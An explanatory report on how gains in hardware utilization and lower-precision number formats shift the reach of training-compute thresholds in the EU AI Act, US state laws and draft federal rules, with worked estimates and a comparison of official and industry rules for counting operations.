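# How Systems Efficiency Gains Affect Training-Compute Thresholds in AI Regulation

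## Training compute, utilization and the thresholds built on them

A training-compute threshold is the amount of computation, usually measured in arithmetic operations, above which a law or proposed law places extra duties on an artificial intelligence model. Under the European Union's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model (one that can do many different tasks, like the models behind chatbots) has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Its developer must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. California and New York set their thresholds ten times higher, at 10^26, as Rijo (2026) notes in *Explaining frontier model*.

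The thresholds stay fixed while developers keep finding ways to get more training out of the chips they already have, for instance by keeping them busier or storing numbers in fewer bits. Whether these gains affect a threshold depends on what it counts and how developers calculate the total.

### Operations and speed

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which is one multiplication or one addition. Floating point is the format computers use for numbers with fractional parts. A model is a very large set of numeric values, called parameters, and training adjusts them step by step as the computer works through a body of data. Nearly all of the arithmetic is matrix multiplication, which combines large grids of numbers.

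Training compute is the total number of operations performed, while speed is measured in operations per second (FLOP/s). The law journal article *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* likens training compute to the distance a car has travelled, which makes a chip's FLOP/s the speedometer reading. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, use the example of Nvidia's A100, an AI training processor that can run at 312 trillion FLOP/s. At full speed for a week (604,800 seconds), one A100 performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP. At that rate, a developer could reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP with about 53,000 A100s running for one week or 5,300 running for ten weeks.

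Many writers use "FLOPs" for the total number of operations and "FLOPS" for operations per second. The technical guide *FLOP, FLOPs, FLOPS, IsoFLOP* warns that confusing the two produces errors of a factor of ten or more.

### Peak performance, number formats and utilization

Peak performance is a chip's theoretical maximum speed, which manufacturers list on the data sheet. Nvidia's H100 has a peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s for 16-bit numbers, or about 3.6 × 10^18 FLOP per hour.

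A chip's peak speed depends on the number format, which is the number of bits, or binary digits, used to hold each number. FP32 uses 32 bits, FP16 and BF16 both use 16 but divide them differently between range and accuracy, FP8 uses eight, and FP4 uses four. Shorter numbers are less exact, but they take up less memory, and the chip can process more of them at once. According to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, speed usually doubles each time the length is halved, so moving from FP32 to FP16 can cut training time in half. Estimating training compute from the hardware therefore requires knowing the format. The developers of MedBERT, a medical language model, trained it for a week on a single chip but did not report the format or whether they had used the chip's faster matrix circuits. These missing details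 could change the estimate by a factor of four, according to *Estimation*, the methods page of Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of AI models.

Real training runs fall well short of peak. Utilization is the share of peak performance that a run achieves, and Epoch AI puts it at around 30–50% for large runs. Several things hold it down:

- Some steps, such as adding two arrays or rescaling a set of values, involve little arithmetic but a lot of data. The chip's arithmetic circuits sit idle while the data arrives from memory.
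- A large model does not fit on one chip. Developers spread it over thousands, and the chips have to exchange results at every step. Unless a chip can compute while it communicates, it waits.
- Developers often arrange chips like an assembly line, each group handling some of the model's layers. The last group has nothing to do until the first batch reaches it, and the first group has nothing to do at the end. With four groups and twelve batches the whole job takes fifteen turns, of which each group works twelve, so a fifth of the capacity goes to waste.
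- Loading data and saving copies of the model take time too, though usually less.

Two measures of utilization can give different values for the same training run. Hardware utilization includes the work of recomputing intermediate results, which developers often discard to save memory. Model FLOP utilization (MFU) counts only the operations the model itself requires, so it is never higher than hardware utilization.

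### Two ways to estimate training compute

One method starts from the hardware. The European Commission (2025), in its guidelines for developers of general-purpose models, writes it as

C = N × L × H × U

where C is training compute, N the number of chips, L the length of the run in seconds, H the peak performance of each chip and U the average utilization. The Commission's example is an image-generating model whose developer reported 200,000 chip-hours on A100s. That is 200,000 × 3,600 seconds. With a peak of 300 trillion FLOP/s and an assumed utilization of 50%, the product is about 10^23 FLOP.

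The other method ignores the hardware and counts the arithmetic in the model. For a standard language model,

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens in the training data (a token is a word or a piece of one). The six has a simple origin. To make a prediction, the computer uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition for every token, which makes two operations. To work out how to correct the parameters afterwards, it does about twice as much work again, which makes four more. The Commission's example is a language model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens, and 6 × (3.8 × 10^9) × (3.3 × 10^12) is about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP.

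The shortcut needs adjusting for some designs. A mixture-of-experts model uses only part of its network for each token, so only the active parameters count. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, for example, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion per token. Very long texts also add operations that the shortcut leaves out. The error is still often small. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues compared the shortcut's estimate of 3.8 × 10^25 operations with a detailed count of 4.06 × 10^25, a gap of about 6%.

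When the necessary facts are available, counting operations and using the hardware formula give roughly the same result, usually within a factor of two. The choice between them depends on which facts can be obtained. Epoch AI prefers counting operations because outsiders generally have to guess the utilization figure in the hardware formula. Erben and colleagues recommend the hardware formula to regulators because it works for any training method and doesn't require developers to reveal the model's design or the size of its training data. Regulators have separate rules for deciding which operations count toward the total.

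Developers can also combine the two formulas to measure utilization, by dividing the operations the model needed by the operations the chips could have performed at peak. For example, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 2 trillion tokens needs 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP. If 2,000 H100s finished the job in twelve days, they could have performed about 2.05 × 10^24 FLOP at peak in that time, so the run's MFU was 41%.

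### Systems gains and algorithmic gains

Suppose the developer of that model rewrites the software so that the chips spend less time waiting, and utilization rises from 41% to 60%. The same run now takes a little over eight days. This is a systems efficiency gain because the same chips train faster and what the model has to learn stays the same. Switching to a shorter number format also counts, provided that it does not make the model noticeably worse. Erben and colleagues find that FP32 and FP16 models with the same operation count perform almost equally well.

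An algorithmic efficiency gain is a change in the model's design, data or training method that allows developers to reach the same capability with fewer operations. The usual example is Chinchilla, a 2022 study by Hoffmann and colleagues. For each of several budgets of operations, they trained models with different mixes of parameters and training data and looked for the mix with the fewest prediction errors. Earlier research had advised developers to increase parameters about three times as fast as data, but Hoffmann and colleagues found that the two should grow at the same rate. A developer who followed the new advice got a better model for the same number of operations, on the same chips running at the same speed.

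Systems efficiency gains and better training recipes often arrive together, and they look alike from outside because either lets a developer do more with a given cluster. The difference matters for thresholds because the 70-billion-parameter model still needs 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP after the software rewrite, whereas a better recipe reduces the operations needed for the same result.

### Why lawmakers chose training compute

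Lawmakers want to identify early the few models that might cause large-scale harm, and Heim and Koessler argue that training compute is the best available measure for this initial screening. Researchers have found regular relationships, called scaling laws, between a model's training compute and its loss, or prediction error, and models with lower loss tend to be better at practical tasks. A developer can calculate training compute before training begins, from the planned design and the amount of data, whereas capabilities can be tested only once a model exists. Outsiders can check it too, because a cloud company that rents out the chips knows roughly how much compute a customer has used without seeing the model. Training cost also rises with compute. At Heim and Koessler's price of $1.80 an hour for an H100, which they acknowledge is optimistic, a run of 10^25 operations costs about $7 million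 and one of 10^26 about $70 million, so most start-ups and university groups fall outside the scope of such thresholds. The measure is also hard to evade, because a developer who cuts operations to stay under the threshold without changing its methods ends up with a weaker model.

The first of these reasons is the weakest. Compute predicts loss, loss predicts capability and capability predicts risk, but each only loosely, and Heim and Koessler themselves call compute a very crude proxy for risk. The link between loss and capability has weakened since they wrote. Kaplan (2026), chief science officer of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training. Loss does not reflect the reinforcement learning that follows, in which models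 learn skills such as writing code and solving science problems. The Commission has conceded that compute is an "imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities" (quoted in Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*), but still regards it as the most suitable measure for now.

Heim and Koessler propose using the threshold only as a filter. Crossing it would trigger notification and testing, and the test results would determine which safety measures the developer must take. A filter can be useful despite some errors, but it is harder to defend if the errors grow every year, so efficiency gains matter even to people who never thought compute was a precise measure.

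### Operations, capacity and cost thresholds

Lawmakers have attached duties to three different quantities. One is the total number of operations used to train a model. The EU sets its threshold at 10^25 operations, and California and New York also base theirs on operations.

A capacity threshold applies to a computing cluster based on its theoretical speed, regardless of how its owner uses it. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked on returning to office, included one alongside a threshold of 10^26 operations. The order required anyone with a cluster theoretically capable of 10^20 operations per second for AI training to report it. That speed is equivalent to about 100,000 H100s at their 16-bit peak. According to Erben and colleagues, xAI's Memphis cluster became the first single installation to reach that number, in July 2024. A cluster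 exactly at the limit would perform 10^26 operations in 11.5 days at full utilization, or 29 days at 40% utilization.

California's Senate Bill 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024 and the governor vetoed, combined a compute threshold with a cost threshold. It would have covered new models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but only if that computing cost more than $100 million at market prices. At Heim and Koessler's prices, a run just over 10^26 operations would have cost less than that, so the bill would not have covered the model.

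A threshold drifts when its number stays the same but the models or developers it captures change. EU legislators anticipated this kind of drift in Article 51(3) of the AI Act (text at ai-act-law.eu), which requires the Commission to amend the thresholds when necessary to reflect the state of the art, for reasons including "algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency". In April 2026, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* reported that tens of models would soon pass the EU threshold, which dates from 2023, and that the Commission had not committed to changing it.

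In the United States the complaint is the reverse. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said on 4 December 2026 that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, according to the Chinese technology news site IT之家 (2026, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*). Anthropic now favours a threshold of 10^25. McCandlish credited much of the recent progress to better algorithms, but his remarks do not establish how much better use of the hardware contributed. It is unclear whether a fixed threshold still captures the same models if the same chips do more training each year.

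## Which thresholds move when hardware is used more efficiently

A developer whose training software improves can either train the model it had already planned and finish sooner, or run its chips for the same time and train a larger model. When utilization rises from 41% to 60%, the training run for the 70-billion-parameter model discussed earlier shrinks from twelve days to a little over eight. The run still uses the same number of operations, so the model's position relative to an operations threshold doesn't change, but the developer's chip-hours and rental bill both fall by about a third. Under a rule that counted chip-hours or dollars, the model could drop out of scope because its developer had written better software.

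If the developer keeps the chips running for the full twelve days, the chips perform about 46% more operations for the same chip-hours and cost. A rule that counted chip-hours or cost would treat the larger model the same as the smaller one.

### Ten thousand chips for ninety days

On a bigger cluster, the same effect can carry a developer across the EU threshold. Suppose a developer runs 10,000 H100s for 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds. The theoretical maximum, at the 16-bit peak, is

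10,000 × (989 × 10^12) × 7,776,000 ≈ 7.7 × 10^25 FLOP

The share of peak speed that chips deliver, called utilization, varies a lot between companies. xAI's utilization was about 11% over several weeks, according to The Information's *XAI Shows How Hard It Is to Use a Lot of GPUs at Once*, which relied on a person who had seen an internal memo. A researcher at a rival firm told The Information that most of xAI's competitors struggled to pass 40%. A developer might also switch from FP16 to FP8, which roughly doubles the H100's peak speed.

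The table below applies these figures to the 10,000 chips. The last column uses Heim and Koessler's price of $1.80 per chip-hour.

| Utilization and number format | Operations in 90 days | Days to reach 10^25 | Rental cost of 10^25 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11%, FP16 | 8.5 × 10^24 | 106 | $46 million |
| 40%, FP16 | 3.1 × 10^25 | 29 | $13 million |
| 40%, FP8 | 6.2 × 10^25 | 15 | $6 million |

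At 11% utilization the developer stays below 10^25 operations, and at 40% it reaches about three times that number. It crosses the threshold at about 13%. In every row the developer uses the same chips for the same 90 days and pays the same rent, about $39 million. The FP8 figures are close to a best case, because a run that keeps some of its arithmetic in FP16 gains less.

A regulator that multiplied chip-time by peak speed and left out utilization would get 7.7 × 10^25 for both FP16 runs. That is nine times the work the chips did at 11% utilization and two and a half times the work they did at 40%. This method is attractive because cloud companies already record the type of chip and the number of chip-hours for billing. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates this kind of monitoring as deployable today and describes a proposal by Egan and Heim under which cloud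 companies would add up each customer's chip-hours and set warnings at fixed fractions of a regulatory threshold. Converting chip-hours into operations requires a utilization figure, which is not among the billing data that Ansari lists. The H100 has counters that track operations, but its designers meant them for debugging, and Ansari considers them the weakest of the proposed on-chip meters against tampering.

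Using a standard utilization figure only partly fixes the problem. At the 50% that the European Commission assumed in its worked example, the estimate for the 10,000 chips in FP16 is 3.8 × 10^25 operations, regardless of how many they actually performed. The developer at 11% would appear to be well over the threshold after performing fewer than 10^25 operations, and the estimate would not change if its software later improved.

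### What each gain does to each threshold

The next table extends this accounting to three kinds of gain and four kinds of threshold. "Same result" means the developer trains a model as capable as before. "Same chips" means the developer runs the same cluster for the same length of time.

| Gain | Operations performed | Chip-time × peak, no utilization term | Cluster capacity | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
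| Higher utilization | Same result: no change. Same chips: rises in proportion. | Same result: falls. Same chips: no change. | No change | Same result: falls. Same chips: no change. |
| Lower precision (FP16 to FP8) | Same result: no change. Same chips: up to double. | At the FP8 peak, same result: about the same; same chips: doubles. At the FP16 peak, same result: up to half; same chips: no change. | No change, unless the regulator starts rating clusters at their FP8 speed | Same result: falls. Same chips: no change. |
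| Algorithmic gain | Same result: falls. Same chips: no change. | Same result: falls. Same chips: no change. | No change | Same result: falls. Same chips: no change. |

Algorithmic gains erode every compute threshold, because a better training recipe makes a model exactly at the threshold stronger, whether the threshold is set in operations, chip-hours or money. Higher hardware utilization doesn't make a model trained with 10^25 operations more capable, but it lets more developers train one, so an operations threshold tends to capture more developers as systems improve. Higher utilization also lets developers perform more operations with the same money or cluster, and therefore train a stronger model. As a result, a cost or capacity threshold tends to let stronger models through.

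The effect of lower precision on the chip-time column depends on which peak the regulator uses. If an FP8 run takes half as long and the regulator uses the FP8 peak, which is twice as high, the operation count stays the same. If the regulator keeps using the FP16 peak of 989 trillion operations per second, the same model appears to have needed half as many operations. Where chips do FP16 training and FP8 work side by side, Erben and colleagues advise regulators to use the peak for the shortest format, accepting that the total may be too high. The row also assumes that an FP8 operation contributes as much to the finished model as an FP16 one.

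The operations column also depends on which operations a rule counts. If a developer saves memory by recomputing every intermediate result once, it repeats the prediction step, which takes two of the six operations per parameter and token, and the total rises by a third. A model that needs 7.5 × 10^24 operations then takes 10^25. If better memory management makes the recomputation unnecessary, the count falls back below the threshold under a rule that includes every operation the chips perform, but doesn't change under a rule that includes only the operations the model requires.

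Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, favour the inclusive count. They would even include multiplications by zero, since the hardware carries them out anyway, though some training methods produce them in large numbers. They argue that developers with an incentive to make a model look small will find creative ways to use any exclusion. The drawback is that the count depends somewhat on software quality, so a wasteful developer reaches the threshold with a smaller model than a careful one. In the extreme case worked out above, the effect is a third, which is small next to the gap between 11% and 40% utilization.

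### A cluster of 10^20 operations per second

A capacity threshold depends on the number of chips and the performance listed on their data sheets. In 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) in the US Commerce Department drafted a reporting rule that covered clusters with a theoretical maximum above 10^20 operations per second for AI training, regardless of utilization, if the network joining the machines ran faster than 300 gigabits per second. The draft excluded sparsity, a technique in which chips skip zeros and which lets manufacturers advertise higher speeds. It counted a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations.

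A cluster exactly at this limit would need about 105 days to perform 10^26 operations at 11% utilization, 58 days at 20% and 23 days at 50%. BIS also set a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations for individual training runs, so a report about a cluster gives advance notice that its owner could soon train a model that large. Better software that raises utilization from 11% to 50% shortens that notice from 105 days to 23. The draft rule partly made up for the shorter notice by requiring companies to report activities they planned for the next six months, though that depends on companies knowing their plans and disclosing them.

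Efficiency also lets a smaller cluster complete the same training run. To perform 10^26 operations in 90 days, a company needs about 118,000 H100s at 11% utilization, 65,000 at 20% and 26,000 at 50%. At peak FP16 performance, only the 118,000-chip cluster exceeds the reporting threshold for clusters, 10^20 operations per second. The company with 26,000 chips would still have had to report the training run, but its cluster would have been about a quarter of the reportable size. Under a rule with only a capacity threshold, the company would not have had to report the run.

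The threshold can also move because the draft's definition doesn't specify a number format. The limit is about 100,000 H100s at their peak FP16 speed but about 50,000 at their peak FP8 speed, so a company with 60,000 H100s is in scope only if the FP8 peak counts. The format the company actually uses makes no difference, because the theoretical maximum doesn't depend on what the chips are doing. But as more developers train in FP8, it becomes harder to argue that the FP8 peak is not a maximum speed "for AI training". Capacity thresholds may therefore move in steps, when a regulator accepts a new format, rather than gradually as software improves.

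### A hundred million dollars

At $1.80 an hour, $100 million rents about 56 million H100-hours. At 30% utilization, the chips perform 5.9 × 10^25 operations in that time. If software improvements raise utilization to 60%, they perform 1.2 × 10^26. A developer can therefore train with twice as many operations before reaching a $100 million threshold.

California's vetoed Senate Bill 1047 would have covered only models that exceeded both 10^26 operations and $100 million in training cost. Doubling utilization from 30% to 60% would have changed which condition determined coverage. At 30% utilization, a run of 10^26 operations costs about $169 million, so any model over the operations threshold also exceeds the cost threshold. At 60%, the same run costs about $84 million, so models between 10^26 and 1.2 × 10^26 operations would not have been covered, and that range would have widened with each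 further improvement. These figures assume a constant rental price, but the price might rise, since a chip that does twice as much useful work is worth more to renters.

Cost estimates for compute thresholds already include assumptions about hardware efficiency. Heim and Koessler's figure of $70 million for 10^26 operations implies that each H100 averages about 72% of its FP16 peak, far above what the rival researcher called difficult. The same throughput is easier to reach in FP8, where it is 36% of peak. *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2024), uses a slightly more favourable assumption of 40% efficiency in FP8. A developer that trains in FP16 at 40% efficiency would pay about $126 million for the same 10^26 operations and would have been within the bill's scope.

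Casper and colleagues recommend separate cost and compute triggers, either of which would bring a model into scope, mainly to prevent gaming. Data written by people costs a lot but takes no computation, while data generated by another model is cheap but takes a lot of computation, so a developer can adjust the mix to keep one of the two totals low. Separate triggers also solve most of the efficiency problem. When throughput doubles, developers can do more training before reaching the cost trigger, but the compute trigger still applies at 10^26 operations. Senate Bill 1047 required both conditions, so its coverage would have shrunk whenever either became harder to meet.

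### Why efficiency brings more developers into scope

Heim and Koessler find one of the AI Act's reasons for amending its thresholds, "increased hardware efficiency", ambiguous and think it "might reflect a misunderstanding". They argue that a model's capability depends on the number of operations used to train it and the quality of the methods, not on the price of those operations. Cheaper operations therefore don't change the risk from a model trained with 10^25 operations, so they give regulators no reason to lower the threshold. Lower prices do let more developers afford 10^25 operations, which brings smaller companies into scope, spreads the regulatory burden, and gives the regulator more models to oversee. Heim and Koessler acknowledge this as a possible reason to raise the threshold, but say that regulators who do so are accepting more risk.

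In their account, algorithmic progress favours a lower threshold because developers need fewer operations for a given capability, but it also favours a higher one because more developers can reach that capability. Hardware efficiency favours only a higher threshold.

Heim and Koessler have in mind better chips, which offer more operations per dollar. Whether the argument also covers better use of existing chips can be worked out from a model that Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, constructed. It has two steps. A developer's investment i, in dollars, buys a compute budget b, in operations, at a rate that depends on the hardware:

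b = f_h(i)

The budget then produces a model with performance p, at a rate that depends on the algorithms:

p = f_a(b)

Performance here means something directly measurable, such as prediction error. Utilization and number format belong in the first step. With a rental price of r dollars per chip-hour, a peak speed of H operations per second and a utilization of U, the budget is

b = (i ÷ r) × 3,600 × H × U

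Doubling U has the same effect on b as halving the rental price and leaves f_a unchanged, so a systems gain affects an operations threshold the same way a cheaper chip does. Studies that track operations per dollar usually rely on the peak speeds in data sheets. The trend that Heim and Koessler cite, a doubling every 2.1 years for machine-learning processors, comes from such data, so improvements in utilization add to it.

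Pilz and colleagues separate the consequences into two effects. They adapted the distinction from *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (Tucker and colleagues, 2020), which applied it to gains that let developers train with less data. The access effect is that a given level of performance requires less investment, so more developers can reach it. The performance effect is that a given investment buys higher performance, so every developer, including the richest, can reach higher performance than before. In the example of the 10,000 chips, raising utilization from 11% to 40% cuts the cost of 10^25 operations from $46 million to $13 million, which is the access effect. The performance effect is that a developer already spending $39 million now gets 3.1 × 10^25 operations instead of 8.5 × 10^24.

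Pilz and colleagues imagine a large investor, a mid-sized company and an individual, each with a constant budget, and a capability that appears once a model reaches some level of performance. As efficiency improves, the large investor obtains the capability first. The company and eventually the individual follow, but by then the large investor has moved on to models that neither of them can train. The pattern has precedents at small scale. The cost of training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, fell from more than $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021 through a mixture of hardware and algorithmic progress.

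The number of developers the access effect adds depends on how many have budgets just too small to reach a threshold. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2024), BIS estimated that no more than 15 companies exceeded the model and cluster thresholds in its 2024 draft. Clark thought that very few American companies had spent $100 million on a single training run, but that many companies had spent more than $10 million, probably including the French developer Mistral. He predicted that the EU would have to regulate far more companies than it had expected. At $1.80 an hour and 40% utilization, $10 million buys 7.9 × 10^24 operations in FP16 and 1.6 × 10^25 in FP8, so switching from FP16 to FP8 is enough to take a company with about that budget across the EU threshold.

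### Where the argument fails

Heim and Koessler's argument holds best for a threshold that counts operations and aims at a fixed level of capability. Their premise is that efficiency doesn't change capability per operation, but efficiency does raise capability per dollar and per chip. If the law counts dollars or cluster capacity, regulators therefore have reason to lower the threshold, the opposite of what the argument implies for operations. To keep a $100 million threshold at the same number of operations after throughput doubles, regulators would have to cut it to $50 million.

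The AI Act does count operations, but it may not aim at a fixed level of capability. It defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. Heim and Koessler read this as a moving target, since legislators who meant the most advanced models of a particular date would have specified the date. On this reading, the phrase about hardware efficiency makes sense. If the leading developers double their utilization and use the gain to train models with twice as many operations, a model trained with 10^25 operations is exactly as capable as before, but it is further behind the most advanced models, so there is less reason to call its capabilities high-impact. The threshold should then rise even if no new developer comes into scope. Erben and colleagues, who include Heim, take a similar view. They want the EU threshold to pick out the 10 to 20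 most advanced models and recommend raising it to 10^26, partly because 10^25 would capture earlier-generation models that probably pose no systemic risk.

This reason for raising the threshold differs from Heim and Koessler's and would produce different numbers. A threshold meant to spare small companies should follow the cost of compute, while one meant to stay near the frontier should follow the largest training runs, which have grown by four to five times a year according to Erben and colleagues, much faster than operations per dollar.

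Systems gains can also raise capability per counted operation. Before a large training run, developers test ideas in smaller ones and discard most of the results. Erben and colleagues would leave these discarded experiments out of the total because they advance the field in general more than any one model. Casper and colleagues object that such exclusions let developers omit a substantial part of the development process. If the exclusion stands, a company that doubles its throughput can run twice as many experiments on the same cluster, choose a better recipe, and then train a stronger model with the same official count, which turns the systems gain into an algorithmic one. None of these studies measures the size of this effect, and it probably takes months to appear, but it means that hardware efficiency and capability are less separate in a company that spends its spare compute on research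 than they are in the equations.

A further weakness is that additional developers may increase the total risk. Heim and Koessler treat them mainly as a matter of regulatory burden, because the risk from each model above the threshold is unchanged. But Pilz and colleagues argue that when more developers can build models with a dangerous capability, coordination becomes harder and accidents and misuse become more likely. A regulator that raises the threshold to spare the newcomers stops overseeing the group whose growth creates this risk. The argument for raising it anyway is that new dangers tend to appear first in the models of the largest investors, so overseeing those companies addresses the most severe risks, although Pilz and colleagues limit this claim to "at least for a time". After that, defences against the older capability have to be in place, and a higher threshold does not help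 build them.

The prediction that efficiency brings more developers into scope assumes that all developers get the gains, an assumption that Pilz and colleagues start from and then relax. Large companies employ more researchers, keep more of their methods secret and in some cases design their own chips, so they can make gains that others don't get. Spreading a training run over more chips also creates bottlenecks that lower utilization, so the largest clusters can have the most room to improve. xAI, with about 500,000 chips at 11% utilization, was getting as much work out of them as a company with 137,500 identical chips at 40%. If xAI reached 40%, its output would rise by a factor of 3.6, while a smaller company already at 40% would gain nothing. Such improvements make the largest training runs larger but barely change the number of developers above 10^25 operations.

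## How current rules count operations

Most laws that set a threshold of 10^25 or 10^26 operations do not explain how to count them. The European Union gives the most guidance. Its AI Act sets the threshold, and the European Commission has published instructions for calculating a model's total. New York and California name some of the training stages that count but leave other questions open, including how to treat number formats, utilization and repeated work. The same model could therefore be above or below the threshold, depending on how a law is read.

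### The European presumption

Under Article 51 of the AI Act, a general-purpose model is classed as having "systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities, which regulators judge with technical tools such as benchmarks, or if the Commission designates it as equivalent. A model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to have high-impact capabilities. EU legislators amended the Act in 2026 through the Digital Omnibus, according to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), but did not change this threshold. The European Commission's *Article 51*, which reproduces the consolidated text as at 27 July 2026, still gives 10^25.

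The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set out how a developer can contest the presumption. The developer sends its arguments with its notification, bears the burden of proof, and has to meet the duties while the Commission decides. Pointing to safeguards doesn't help, because the Commission holds that a model with good safeguards still poses systemic risks, which the developer must keep assessing.

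Evidence that a model is well behind the frontier can help its developer argue for an exemption. The Commission considers benchmark scores and how far the training compute exceeds 10^25, and it does not treat "high-impact capabilities" as a fixed level. Heim and Koessler had already inferred from the Act's wording that the level isn't fixed. If the leading developers use better software to train ever larger models, the case for exempting a model trained with 1.2 × 10^25 operations gets stronger each year, even though the threshold hasn't changed. But each developer has to notify the Commission and argue its own case.

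Developers must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that they will. They allocate chips long before a run begins, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total before pretraining and, if the estimate is below the threshold, to keep checking it.

Better software can make such an estimate wrong. At an average utilization of 12%, 10,000 H100s running for 90 days would perform 9.2 × 10^24 operations, and the developer would have nothing to report. If its engineers raise the average to 15% and use the extra speed to train on more data, the total becomes 1.15 × 10^25, and the developer has two weeks to notify the Commission. If they train on the original amount of data and finish early, the total stays at 9.2 × 10^24.

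The Commission treats everything a developer does to its own model after the large pretraining run starts, even after release, as part of the same model's lifecycle. Compute used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning therefore adds to the model's total, and a model that was under the threshold at launch can cross it later.

### What the Commission counts

Article 3(67) of the EU AI Act defines a floating-point operation as any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers, however many bits they have. Under the Commission's guidelines, developers should count all operations equally, whatever their precision. An FP8 multiplication counts as much as an FP32 one, so switching to lower precision doesn't change the total for the same model.

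Recital 111, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, deals with which activities count. It covers work intended to make the model more capable before deployment, such as pretraining, generating synthetic data and fine-tuning. The Commission turns this into a general rule that developers should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, and then works through particular cases:

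- If a developer generates 100 samples of private synthetic data and trains on the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts. Compute used to generate publicly accessible data does not.
- If a developer merges the parameters of several models, the compute used to train each of them counts.
- Testing does not count, including red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave.
- Exploratory research and failed experiments do not count if they improved the model only through what people learned from them.
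- In distillation, a smaller model learns from a larger "teacher". The compute used to train the teacher does not count. Nor does training auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score answers during reinforcement learning.
- Recomputing intermediate results to save memory does not count.

Exploratory research doesn't count toward the reported training compute, so a company can use a systems efficiency gain to run more experiments and report the same total for a stronger model.

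The exclusion for teacher models was a late change. The European Commission's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines to clarify the scope* (2025), a working document circulated in April 2025, counted teacher models, according to Casper and colleagues. Under the final text, a developer could train a teacher with 5 × 10^25 operations and use it to train a student with 8 × 10^24. The student's total would include the compute the teacher used to generate private training data but not the compute used to train the teacher. If it also put the teacher on the market, the developer would have to report the teacher's total separately.

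### A 30% margin and an undefined utilization figure

Developers may use any estimation method as long as they judge the true total to be within 30% of the figure they report. A report of 9.9 × 10^24 operations, for example, allows for a true total anywhere from 6.9 × 10^24 to 1.29 × 10^25. If the true total is between roughly 7 × 10^24 and 1.3 × 10^25, an honest estimate could therefore fall on either side of the threshold.

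In the hardware formula, any error in utilization produces a proportional error in the total. The Commission asks developers to use the average utilization their chips achieved or are expected to achieve, and its examples assume 50% only as an illustration. An estimate that used 50% would stay within the margin only if true utilization were between 35% and 65%.

The guidelines also call for "GPU utilisation" without specifying whether this is hardware utilization, which includes recomputation, or model FLOP utilization (MFU), which leaves it out. Only MFU fits the Commission's exclusion of recomputation. A developer that recomputes every intermediate result once and enters hardware utilization overstates its total by a third.

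The choice of peak speed causes a similar problem. The Commission's examples use 16-bit peak speeds of 300 trillion operations per second for the A100 and 989 trillion for the H100. Equal counting works for an FP8 run only if the developer uses the FP8 peak or measures utilization against the 16-bit peak, which can give a figure above 100%. The guidelines mention neither adjustment.

Documentation offers some protection against these errors. Developers must record their assumptions and uncertainties. A notification triggered by the threshold should give the total to two significant figures and describe how the developer estimated it. An official who knows typical utilization figures could spot a copied 50%, but might miss a figure that was off by ten percentage points.

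### The industry's counting rules

The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI companies, set out earlier counting rules in *Measuring Training Compute*, which Casper and colleagues date to 2024. These recommendations are voluntary and set no threshold, but they matter because many of the companies that would have to report training compute under these laws belong to the Forum.

The Forum agrees with the Commission on precision. It recommends counting every numerical operation equally, including integer operations, because it regards the total number as the main driver of capability. It also leaves out recomputation and discarded versions of a model. It accepts approximations that together change the total by less than 5%, such as ignoring some smaller steps in the network.

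The difference that matters most for efficiency gains is in the hardware method, which the Forum describes as chip-days multiplied by the chip's peak operations, with no term for utilization. Suppose a developer trains a model in FP16 on H100s using 5 × 10^25 operations, half the American thresholds of 10^26. At 40% utilization, the Forum's method gives 1.25 × 10^26, which is above the thresholds. If better software raises utilization to 60%, the method gives 8.3 × 10^25 for the same number of operations, which is below them.

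The Forum considers counting from the model's design more precise and often preferable. It suggests the hardware method for an initial assessment that narrows down which models need closer attention. An overestimate is acceptable at that stage because a careful count can later rule out models that were flagged unnecessarily. But the hardware method can underestimate if a developer trains in FP8 and uses the 16-bit peak in the calculation. At 60% of their FP8 peak, H100s perform 1.2 times as many operations as the 16-bit peak allows, so the estimate is about 17% too low.

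The Forum also recommends that developers report only the best variant of a model in each fixed period, such as every six months, if several variants exceed a threshold. It treats separately trained models that work together in one product, such as a chatbot and its safety filter, as having separate totals.

### The dispute over recomputation

The Forum argues that operations repeated to save memory shouldn't count because they only recompute information the chips could have stored, and don't make the model more capable. The Commission's exclusion follows the same logic, since its general rule covers only compute that contributes to capabilities.

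Casper and colleagues disagree and favour the inclusive count. They argue that excluding operations such as recomputation and discarded branches would let developers "game the system by omitting substantial portions of their development process from oversight".

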